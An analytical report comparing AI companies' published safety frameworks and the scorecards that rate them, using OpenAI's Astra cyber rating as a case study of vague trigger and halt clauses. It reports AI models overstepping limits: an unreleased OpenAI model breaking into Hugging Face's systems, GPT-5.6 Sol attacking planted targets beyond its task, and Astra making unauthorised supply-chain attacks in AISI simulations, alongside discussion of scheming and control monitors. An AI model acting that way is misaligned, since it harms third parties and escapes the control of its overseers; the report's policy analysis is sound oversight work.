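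The composite is good evidence that companies can write stronger clauses, since some company has already published each of them, but it is weaker evidence that one company could adopt them all. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies behind the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they promise, which makes it easier for them to promise a lot. The composite score is also probably somewhat high, because any rater makes some generous mistakes and some harsh ones, and picking the best of twelve scores 65 times tends to select the generous ones.

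### Two broader scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on six equally weighted domains, only one of which is their safety frameworks. The other five are risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators across the six domains. Seven experts then gave letter grades, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered within a domain. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32.

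In the safety frameworks domain, the panel uses SaferAI's four dimensions and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but sets its own grades. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, each got a D− although neither has published a framework. Reviewers gave them a little credit for having safety teams and signing general commitments. They also criticised the leading companies for retreating from earlier pledges to pause. The grades therefore reflect a company's history and staffing as well as the text of its framework.

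AI Lab Watch (2025), run by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, rates what companies are doing to prevent extreme risks. Of its seven categories, testing models for dangerous capabilities has the largest weight, at 27 per cent. Preparing for scheming, in which models secretly subvert safety measures to gain power, counts for 21 per cent, and supporting safety research counts for 14. In July 2025 Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 27 per cent, followed by Google DeepMind with 21, OpenAI with 17 and Meta with 5.

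Stein-Perlman acknowledges that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls" and endorses the words on the site more than the numbers. A reader commenting on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the site's redesign, asked what a score of 37 per cent would mean, which is a fair question about all these ratings. Stein-Perlman argued that the numbers convey a lot of real information and are much better than nothing. That seems right as long as nobody relies on small differences between scores.

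### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's rating but 16 points behind it in AI Lab Watch's. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments. They find that Meta commits more explicitly to modelling threats and monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind uses more wording that leaves it discretion. Other raters also count published research and model cards, the reports that accompany new models.

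Readers can use AI Lab Watch's weights to check how much each category affects the overall score. Google DeepMind scored 29 per cent for risk assessment and 56 per cent for safety research, while Meta scored 1 per cent and 28 per cent.

Risk assessment: 0.27 × (29 − 1) = 7.6 points

Safety research: 0.14 × (56 − 28) = 3.9 points

The other five categories together: 4.9 points

Testing explains nearly half of the gap between the two companies on this scorecard, and research output explains about a quarter. Google DeepMind would still be far ahead if Stein-Perlman had left research out. A company can get credit for tests it has run and reported without promising to run them again.

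SaferAI's own rating contains a similar tension. The two companies score almost the same on risk identification, at 23 and 22 per cent, but for opposite reasons. Google DeepMind covers more dangers, including manipulation and models that resist human control, whereas METR lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta. Google DeepMind therefore scores 43 per cent for covering known risks, against Meta's 18. Meta describes the dangers it covers in more detail, with published scenarios such as a small group with little skill succeeding at complex laboratory work. It scores 41 per cent for risk modelling, against Google DeepMind's 13.

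Suppose a rater cared only about the modelling and ignored how many dangers a company covers. The overall scores would then be:

Meta: (41 + 27 + 20 + 15)/4 = 26

Google DeepMind: (13 + 21 + 27 + 11)/4 = 18

Meta's lead would grow from one point to eight. Breadth deserves credit, since a detailed plan for two dangers doesn't address a third. But breadth is different from concreteness, and in these scores it nearly cancels out Meta's advantage in concreteness.

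Meta's one-point lead is too small to mean much. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), which appears to use the same criteria, earlier gave Meta 33 per cent for this dimension and Google DeepMind 17. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework, which may explain its rise to 22. Stelling and colleagues mention only Google DeepMind and xAI as having changed their frameworks during the analysis, so Meta's fall from 33 to 23 probably came from raters reading the same document differently. A ten-point change in this dimension changes the overall score by 2.5 points, more than twice Meta's lead.

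The Future of Life Institute's panel puts Google DeepMind slightly ahead even when it grades only the frameworks, under SaferAI's headings. It was grading newer versions by then, but its comments suggest that it also judges different things. The winter edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive and noted that it had the only thresholds based on outcomes, but judged the trigger for safeguards "too high". In the summer edition, reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but faulted the framework for narrowing which risks count. Calling a threshold too high is a judgement about adequacy, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria would not catch a dangerous threshold that a company states very clearly.

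### How much of each rating is about concreteness?

Judging by SaferAI's weights, roughly 20 of the 100 available points depend on whether the framework defines its risk tolerance, its thresholds, the required strength of its safeguards, and the point at which the company would stop development. These criteria closely match the trigger and action elements. Another 50 points, for treatment and governance, depend only partly on how specific the framework is. A company earns some of them by saying exactly who decides, for example, but earns others for having an internal audit or a culture of speaking up, so stating clearly that nobody audits its decisions would earn it nothing.

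The remaining 30 points have less to do with concreteness. Fifteen are for the range of known and unknown dangers the company looks for, ten are for modelling how harm would happen, and five are for justifying the thresholds and consulting others about the risk tolerance. Modelling can make a trigger more definite, as Meta's scenarios do, so a more generous count would include some of its ten points under concreteness.

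The estimate for the Index requires assuming that reviewers give SaferAI's headings the same weights SaferAI does, and that they weight the indicators within a domain equally. Frameworks make up a sixth of the overall grade. Two of the four indicators under existential safety are about research.

| Rating | Concreteness of the text | Range of risks or topics covered | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
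| Alaga and colleagues | About 14%, through transparency, if all criteria count equally | No separate share | None |
| METR | None | Everything: each element is present or absent | None |
| Stelling and colleagues | 20% clearly, up to 70% with the mixed criteria | 15% | None |
| Future of Life Institute | 3% clearly, up to 12% with the mixed criteria | At least 2.5% | About 8% |
| AI Lab Watch | No category of its own | No separate share | 14% |

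Much of what the table omits is conduct, such as tests the company has run or harm its products have done. Conduct is reasonable to grade and arguably matters more than wording, but including it makes a company's overall grade in the Index a poor guide to how definite its promises are. Even SaferAI's total needs to be split into its component scores before anyone uses it to judge that.

### The yardstick, the raters and the dates

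Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. Nuclear power and aviation, two of the industries it draws on, had decades to develop their methods, often by learning from accidents, and some of the equivalent methods for AI may not exist. The researchers chose a high standard because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. A score of 34 per cent is therefore not comparable to an exam mark. Differences of more than a few points between companies are more informative than how far their scores fall short of 100.

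SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third in its scoring, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Three of them also helped to write the risk-management scheme on which the criteria are based, so G42's framework could fit the criteria well even without favouritism in the scoring. Excluding G42 would leave the median at 18 per cent but would probably lower the composite, because some of the best governance clauses are in its framework.

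The scores are also becoming outdated. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that version dates from May 2025 and was replaced on 24 February 2026. NAVER and Google DeepMind have also replaced the versions SaferAI scored. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the study's figures are best treated as a record of what companies had promised by late 2025.

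Anthropic's revision also shows that a company could drop a commitment and lose few points overall. Version 3 removed the earlier promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell short. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". SaferAI's criterion on stopping development is worth 3.25 points out of 100 (0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20), and Anthropic had earned half of that. If a rater gave the new version nothing on that criterion and changed no other score, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points, dropping from 34.25 to about 32.6 per cent, just below OpenAI's 33.25.

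## Do the frameworks say what would trigger action and what the action would be?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all describe dangers that would call for action, usually in enough detail for outsiders to argue about whether a model fits the description. They are vaguer about what they would then do. OpenAI is vaguest about how it would respond to the most dangerous models. This mattered in August 2026, when the company concluded that a model still in development might have reached the top danger level for cyberattacks, for which its framework listed no safeguards.

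METR collected wording from all five companies' frameworks in December 2025. Anthropic has since published version 3.4 of its framework, and Google DeepMind has published version 3.1 of its own. OpenAI judged its 2026 models by the thresholds in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It also wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

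### How much help is "significant"?

The frameworks can be compared most widely on biological weapons. The table paraphrases thresholds from METR's extracts, and the last column lists the evidence each threshold seems to require, inferred from its wording.

| Developer | The threshold | Evidence that would show a model had crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons | A trial in which people with the model get much further than people without it |
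| OpenAI ("High") | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | A similar trial, with 2021 tools for the comparison group |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | The model helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | An estimate of expected harm with and without the model |
| Meta (one of several scenarios) | Small groups with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols | A laboratory trial with such groups |

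Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest to check, because someone has to model the expected harm and then decide whether it is severe. Anthropic and OpenAI describe something a trial could measure, but they don't say how large an effect counts. If novices with the model completed 40 per cent of the steps and novices without it completed 25 per cent, one reader could call the help significant and another could disagree.

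Meta's scenario is more specific. A researcher could design a trial from that one sentence, although they would still have to decide what success rate counts as "consistently". However, Meta bases its thresholds on how far AI would "uniquely enable" a scenario. If some other tool already gave the same help, Meta could argue that its model had not crossed the threshold, even if the groups in the trial succeeded every time.

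OpenAI makes its own phrase more definite by setting pass marks for particular tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the High biological level. Astra scored 56 per cent on 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, where the pass mark was 31 per cent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It fell short on a test about errors in published laboratory protocols, scoring 41 per cent against a mark of 54. On a multiple-choice test of practical know-how it scored 63 per cent against a mark of 80, but OpenAI raised the score to 90 by counting refusals as correct, because a model that refuses may still know the answer. On this basis Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

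A reader can follow that reasoning and dispute it. But the marks are in the system card, so OpenAI can change them from one model to the next without changing the framework. It is already considering retiring two of the four tests because they may have become too easy. That is a sensible reason to keep test scores out of a framework, but it means the framework alone doesn't set the trigger for action.

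A company can also be less committed to the numbers in its framework than it seems. xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most developers, according to METR, but it introduces them as thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize".

The most measurable trigger in OpenAI's framework concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model can reach the "Critical" level by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeping this up for several months. This is a lagging indicator, as OpenAI says, because a company that took three months to confirm a pace of one generation every four weeks would by then be about three generations further on. The framework's other indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", would come sooner, but people could disagree much more about whether a model meets it.

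### How much risk is acceptable?

A risk tolerance sets how much danger may remain after the company has added safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining one. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

OpenAI is a partial exception because it quantifies severity. Under the Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower bar, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. But a risk tolerance also needs a limit on likelihood, and neither document gives one. OpenAI says that it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss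 of control, and that the remaining risk must be within "acceptable levels". SaferAI's finding therefore still holds under the newer framework.

Suppose a company believes that a model could enable an attack that kills 5,000 people, and that its safeguards have cut the chance of this from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 1,000. The expected toll has fallen from 50 deaths a year to 5. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" such risks, but readers can't tell from this promise whether 5 is low enough. If the company had instead promised to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an incident killing more than 1,000 people, readers would know that it had to cut the risk by another factor of ten.

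OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. These conditions are fairly specific, and the duty to announce is valuable, but being more protective than a competitor guarantees little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

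### Restricting release, strengthening security, stopping development

When a model reaches a threshold, the company's main options are to restrict its release, protect it better against theft and escape, or stop developing it. METR found that all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and eleven describe security for model weights. Nine give conditions for halting release, and eight for halting development. Of the five companies compared here, only xAI has no conditions for halting development.

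OpenAI's wording is most definite on security. For models at the High level, OpenAI "will require" practices including multi-factor authentication, logged access to models, round-the-clock incident response staff, and regular outside audits. Some of the practices are generic, but an auditor could check whether most were in place.

The rule on release is worded just as firmly, but its standard is much looser. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk. It lists safeguards that might achieve this, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring users and checking their identities, but says the list is not a definitive checklist. Google DeepMind has similar freedom because it lists measures that its safeguards "may include". Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them.

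That freedom is reasonable because attackers adapt, and a company tied to a fixed list of safeguards might have to maintain a filter that no longer worked. But a company could commit to a result and leave the method open. OpenAI comes close to this by requiring staff to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it to meet. It doesn't publish the threshold values in the framework, so outsiders don't know how effective each safeguard must be.

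Promises to stop development vary the most. Meta firmly states that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, but Meta decides whether mitigation is possible. OpenAI's instruction for Critical models is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's current wording, that it "would strongly consider pausing", is the loosest of the three. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use discretionary language for major steps like these.

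The frameworks' wording is firmest for security practices that companies would want anyway to protect their property, and loosest for the step that would cost them most.

### When has a model become "Critical" for cyberattack?

All five companies and G42 cover cyberattacks, but OpenAI's thresholds are much more specific than G42's. They refer to *exploits*, working methods of attacking a flaw in software, and to *zero-days*, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

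| Threshold | Ability described | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | The model "could facilitate cybersecurity threats" | Almost any answer that is useful to an attacker |
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Automated attacks that succeed on ordinarily protected systems |
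| OpenAI, Critical, by finding flaws | With no human help, the model finds zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working exploits for them | Working exploits for a range of well-protected systems, with no human guidance |
| OpenAI, Critical, by running attacks | The model devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal | A complete attack of a new kind that begins from a short instruction |

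A model counts as Critical if it meets either of the two conditions. OpenAI repeats both almost word for word as "Tier 3" in the Frontier Governance Framework. Neither document defines "hardened" or specifies how many systems count as "many".

Those words mattered when OpenAI tested Astra, because the system card doesn't give a score on any of the benchmarks used that would have counted as Critical. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. OpenAI thought the result might be inflated because Astra could have learned about the flaws in training, so it built a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

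The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken through a browser's defences, but the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

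Irregular, an outside company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate on "Hard" challenges of 39 per cent for Astra, up from 17 per cent for Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

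The two sets of results are compatible, since the tests involved different targets and perhaps different ideas of "hardened". But they show that a company could have defended either rating. OpenAI could have kept Astra at High by pointing to Irregular's result, or by arguing that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. It chose the stricter rating, but wording this vague also allows a developer to be lenient.

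OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the rating on 1 September and described Astra as the first model at that level. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December that its own results supported the rating for both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The institute ran that test with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, so the result supports the capability rating but doesn't show how well OpenAI's safeguards contain the models.

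### What OpenAI had promised to do

The Preparedness Framework contains three passages about what happens at the Critical level. One is a general requirement for safeguards during development. Another, in the table of thresholds, requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". In the third, OpenAI says it has no Critical models yet and expects to update the framework before it has one.

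The framework has no standard for Critical models. Its listed security practices and example safeguards are for High models. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of version 2, noted that the responses to Critical thresholds "are not yet specified".

While working on a test of its hacking ability, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After this accident, OpenAI made its first major stop, pausing some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. The framework's table of thresholds did not require this pause, because it covers models' capabilities rather than incidents they have caused.

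On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It introduced stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring, and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was on hold, and much other work was waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework. Unless OpenAI finished an update in the two weeks before it confirmed the rating, it missed its own expectation that an update would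 come first. The system card of 3 September still uses the 2025 thresholds.

The large run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

The most concrete commitment of the whole episode appeared in the post of 18 August. OpenAI's monitoring system pages its safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". On the five-element scale this might score as follows, next to the framework's instruction to halt development:

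| Commitment | Trigger | Action | Party | Deadline | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after an unresolved alarm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Halt development at Critical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The alarm rule scores 0 for its test because OpenAI did not promise to publish its alarms or how it handled them. The halt rule scores 1 because system cards give outsiders some evidence about a model's rating, although OpenAI chooses which evidence to include.

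The alarm rule also makes part of SaferAI's assessment out of date. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly offered open research directions as their protection against losing control of a model. OpenAI now describes a working monitoring system that, by its estimate, uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what it monitors. OpenAI's written frameworks have changed less. The Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement, and it doesn't attach particular safeguards to the tiers.

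### Did the text settle the matter in advance?

The framework required stronger protection for Astra during development as well as at release. But it didn't specify when OpenAI had to halt, what had to stop, or what would allow work to resume.

The duty to halt could have begun on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, or on 1 September, when it confirmed that level. The Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt applies to models that have reached the level. The framework also requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, but doesn't specify whether OpenAI must halt work on a model that only might have reached it. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice, the duty to halt began on 7 August.

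"Further development" could mean all training of Astra, or only the work that makes it more capable. It could also include future models built in the same way. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls, which is less than the plainest reading of the phrase would cover.

When the halt ends depends on what counts as having "specified" a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that it specified one on 7 August by announcing stricter controls, so it only had to stop work that fell short of them. A critic could reply that a standard must state the level of protection its measures have to reach, and that OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra until it had written one. OpenAI's reading is defensible, but the critic's fits the purpose of the clause better, because the clause would constrain a company very little if the company could satisfy it on the day it applied by announcing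 new controls of its own choosing.

A little more detail would have prevented most of this dispute. For example, OpenAI could have written in 2025 that once it cannot rule out the Critical level for a model, it will stop all training of that model within 24 hours and resume only after publishing the required controls and the test each one has passed. It didn't need to know which controls would be required to write this.

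The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI designates as its framework under California law, also lacks a clause requiring the company to halt development at Tier 3. It bars release if the remaining risk is unacceptable and allows a model's development to continue if the risk is acceptable.

The same uncertainty affected the release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where attackers tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted tempting targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra attempted none. These are large improvements, but the announcement gives no pass mark, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5 per cent was comfortably or barely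 enough.

Less favourable evidence came on 28 September, when the UK institute, AISI, reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The finding doesn't prove the release was a mistake, since simulations can differ from real use. If the framework had set a maximum rate for unauthorised attacks in testing, outsiders could have compared AISI's result with it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run of this kind. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

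## Do the frameworks say who must act and by when?

OpenAI's framework did not specify what had to stop when Astra might have reached the Critical level. It left that decision to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Anthropic's policy is nearly as clear about who decides. Both companies are less clear about who would stop a bad decision in time, and most of their deadlines start from an event that the company itself declares.

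### Who measures, advises, decides and overrules

A clause can name someone to measure how dangerous a model is, advise on what to do about it, make the decision, or overrule it. Naming someone for any of these roles earns the full 2 points for responsible party on the five-element scale. That is generous when the person is an adviser whom the chief executive can ignore, so a coder should record the role alongside the points.

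The table covers Anthropic's July 2026 policy and OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) published its separate framework for regulators in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Internal experts, who assess the risks and draft the Risk Report | Staff who prepare a "Capabilities Report" |
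| Advises | Employees who comment on the draft, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders |
| Decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated person |
| Can overrule | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve in one situation | The board, which "may reverse a decision" |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, approves decisions about models, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives staff reports of possible breaches. The officer may therefore have to judge whether a decision they helped make broke the policy. As a partial safeguard, staff can report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and at least one board member can receive complaints about the officer. But the policy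 doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree about a release.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and elect most of its board. The trust and the board normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. The trust and the board must approve a decision only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in it, meaning that Anthropic argues its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

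If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are now seriously dangerous, but wants to go ahead because its competitors' models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, the board and the trust must agree. If the two executives conclude that the risk is low, they can go ahead and inform the board afterwards. They could therefore go ahead without prior approval if they underestimated the risk.

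Directors can usually overrule or replace a chief executive regardless of the company's safety policy, so Anthropic's board is probably more powerful than the policy suggests. OpenAI, by contrast, states in writing that its board's Safety and Security Committee may require reports and review decisions, and that the full board may reverse them. A power to overrule is optional by nature, so "may" doesn't weaken these clauses the way it would weaken "we may pause". Their weakness is that they don't require the committee to review any particular decision before a release.

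The first role, carrying out the evaluations, is currently the hardest to match to a team at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework does not name the team that must carry out the evaluations. If it did, readers could at least ask whether that team still existed.

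The framework Amazon published in February 2025 requires the evaluation team to report any crossed threshold to the senior vice president responsible for the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. This list is unusually specific, but the framework then leaves the decision to "senior leadership", which could mean any of these people or someone else. G42's framework from the same month gives oversight to a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of the company's own senior staff, so it resembles OpenAI's advisory group more than a board of directors.

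### Clear procedures without clear owners

In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated such arrangements at twelve companies. Nine scored at least 50 per cent on their go/no-go procedures for deciding whether to proceed with a model. However, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0 per cent, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. The companies also scored poorly on risk ownership, which means making a particular person answerable for a particular risk.

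The two results overlap. With twelve scores, the median is halfway between the sixth and the seventh, so a median of 0 means that at least seven companies scored nothing for a risk officer. Nine companies did reasonably well on procedures, and there are only twelve in total:

7 + 9 − 12 = 4

At least four companies must therefore have a fairly clear procedure and no documented risk officer.

A framework can set the order of the steps in a procedure without saying who is responsible between them. Suppose Amazon's evaluators find that a model has crossed the threshold for cyberattacks. They send their report to the three recipients, senior leadership reviews the safeguards, and the model is either released or withheld. If it is released, somebody might find a way around the safeguards six months later. No release decision is pending then, so the go/no-go procedure doesn't apply. The vice president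 may assume that the security officer is dealing with the problem, and the security officer may assume that the developers are.

A score of 0 doesn't prove that a company has no such officer, because Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks document. Having one doesn't guarantee independence either. A designated staff member who shares a decision with the chief executive, as at Anthropic, may find it hard to oppose the chief executive. In other dangerous industries, internal auditors provide a further check on commercial pressure, but seven of the twelve AI companies scored 0 on involving them.

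### Can OpenAI's leaders ignore their advisers?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenAI's division of roles clause by clause. It uses affordance theory, which concerns what an object makes possible for particular people. In the theory's terms, a sign asking passengers to show a ticket *requests* one, because they can walk past it, while a locked turnstile *demands* one.

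In the method's other four categories, an object can *encourage* or *discourage* an action, *refuse* it by making it impossible, or *allow* it. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest because nobody can work around them. Coggins and colleagues applied the categories to OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee, classifying quoted passages by what each passage does for a particular actor.

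| What the clause provides | For whom | How they coded it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership appoints the advisory group | Leadership | Requests that it alone determine who carries out evaluations |
| Leadership can approve or reject the group's advice | Leadership | Allows it to reject the advice |
| Leadership can decide without the group taking part | Leadership | Allows it to bypass evaluations |
| The same clause | Advisory group | Refuses it any power to block such a decision |
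| The board may reverse a decision | Board committee | Requests that it intervene when necessary |

One paper on OpenAI's framework concludes that it requests evaluation of only a few of the 24 kinds of AI risk in a catalogue compiled at MIT, and requires evaluation of none. The paper also concludes that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

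"Demands none" follows partly from the researchers' premise that the framework can't demand anything because it is materially only a PDF file. By that reasoning, even a framework with a fixed date for stopping and an outside inspector would demand nothing, so the category can't separate strong clauses from weak ones. The researchers also code the clause denying the advisory group a veto as "refuses", which is supposed to be as impossible to work around as "demands". If "refuses" can apply to a clause in a PDF, "demands" presumably can too, for example to a clause requiring a test.

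It would be more useful to classify each clause by what it requires of a company that follows it, and to assess enforcement separately. OpenAI's rule that it does not deploy High-capability models until it has sufficiently minimized the risk would then count as a requirement, though a loose one, because leadership decides what is sufficient. It would still be fair to criticize enforcement, because OpenAI designated its other framework under California's law, so the Preparedness Framework lacks that direct legal backing.

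The reading of "Medium" is also open to dispute. The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings because, according to the framework, they "were not operationally involved" in OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the two remaining levels, High and Critical, as the ones that lead to specific commitments. Coggins and colleagues treat the deletion as encouragement to release Medium models. But they also report that OpenAI released its o1 model under the earlier version, after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks. The deletion doesn't make such a release any more attractive, so "allows" seems a better code. Outsiders did lose an early warning, since a Medium rating showed that a model was getting closer to High.

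Some of the other codes are debatable too. The researchers code the power to appoint the advisory group's members as a power over who carries out the evaluations. But the group reviews the Capabilities Report, so this is a power over who advises. The researchers don't report having independent readers code the same clauses, which might have exposed such differences.

They also describe Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, which would mean he helps oversee his own decisions. They cite the announcement that created the committee in May 2024. OpenAI reorganised the committee that September. The computer scientist Zico Kolter became chair, and Altman was no longer a member.

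None of these objections changes the finding that leadership can decide without the advisory group, because the framework states it outright. The group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it can't block a decision by delaying its advice. This is sensible in an emergency, since the chief executive should be able to shut down a model that is attacking other companies' systems without waiting for a meeting. But the clause applies equally to a decision to release a model. OpenAI could have let leadership act alone to add safeguards or stop work, but required the group's written advice before any release. Leadership would still have made the final decision, and the board could have compared it with that advice.

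### Dates, intervals and events

A framework can set a deadline in three ways. It can set a calendar date, which is the same for everyone. It can set a repeating interval, as for a quarterly report. Or it can tie the deadline to an event, with or without a time limit.

| Kind of deadline | Example | When the company is late |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Anthropic will publish a policy proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December 2026 | On 16 December |
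| Interval | Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Six months after the previous report |
| Event with a time limit | Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks | 30 days after a decision that outsiders may not see |
| Event without a time limit | OpenAI will have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model | When it releases the model without them |

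Event-based deadlines are the most common kind in both companies' main frameworks because the frameworks are written in if-then form. They suit dangers whose timing nobody can predict. "Before deployment" is also a strong deadline in one respect, because a company that needs more time for the safeguards has to delay the product. It is much less useful for models that a company keeps for its own use, since there may never be a public release to delay.

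A time limit doesn't help much if the company controls when it starts. Suppose an Anthropic model that only the company's staff use becomes capable of serious sabotage on 1 March. The company's experts disagree about the test results until 1 May, when Anthropic determines that the risk is much greater than before. That determination starts the 30-day limit for publishing its analysis. Anthropic publishes on 30 May, which meets the deadline but is 90 days after the model became capable of serious sabotage.

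It can also be unclear which event starts a deadline. The 30-day rule concerns a model already in internal use. The November finding that Zinner describes, that Anthropic had met its threshold for AI-driven research, was based on expected future models, so on a literal reading it did not start the 30-day period, even though it concerned one of the most serious thresholds in the policy.

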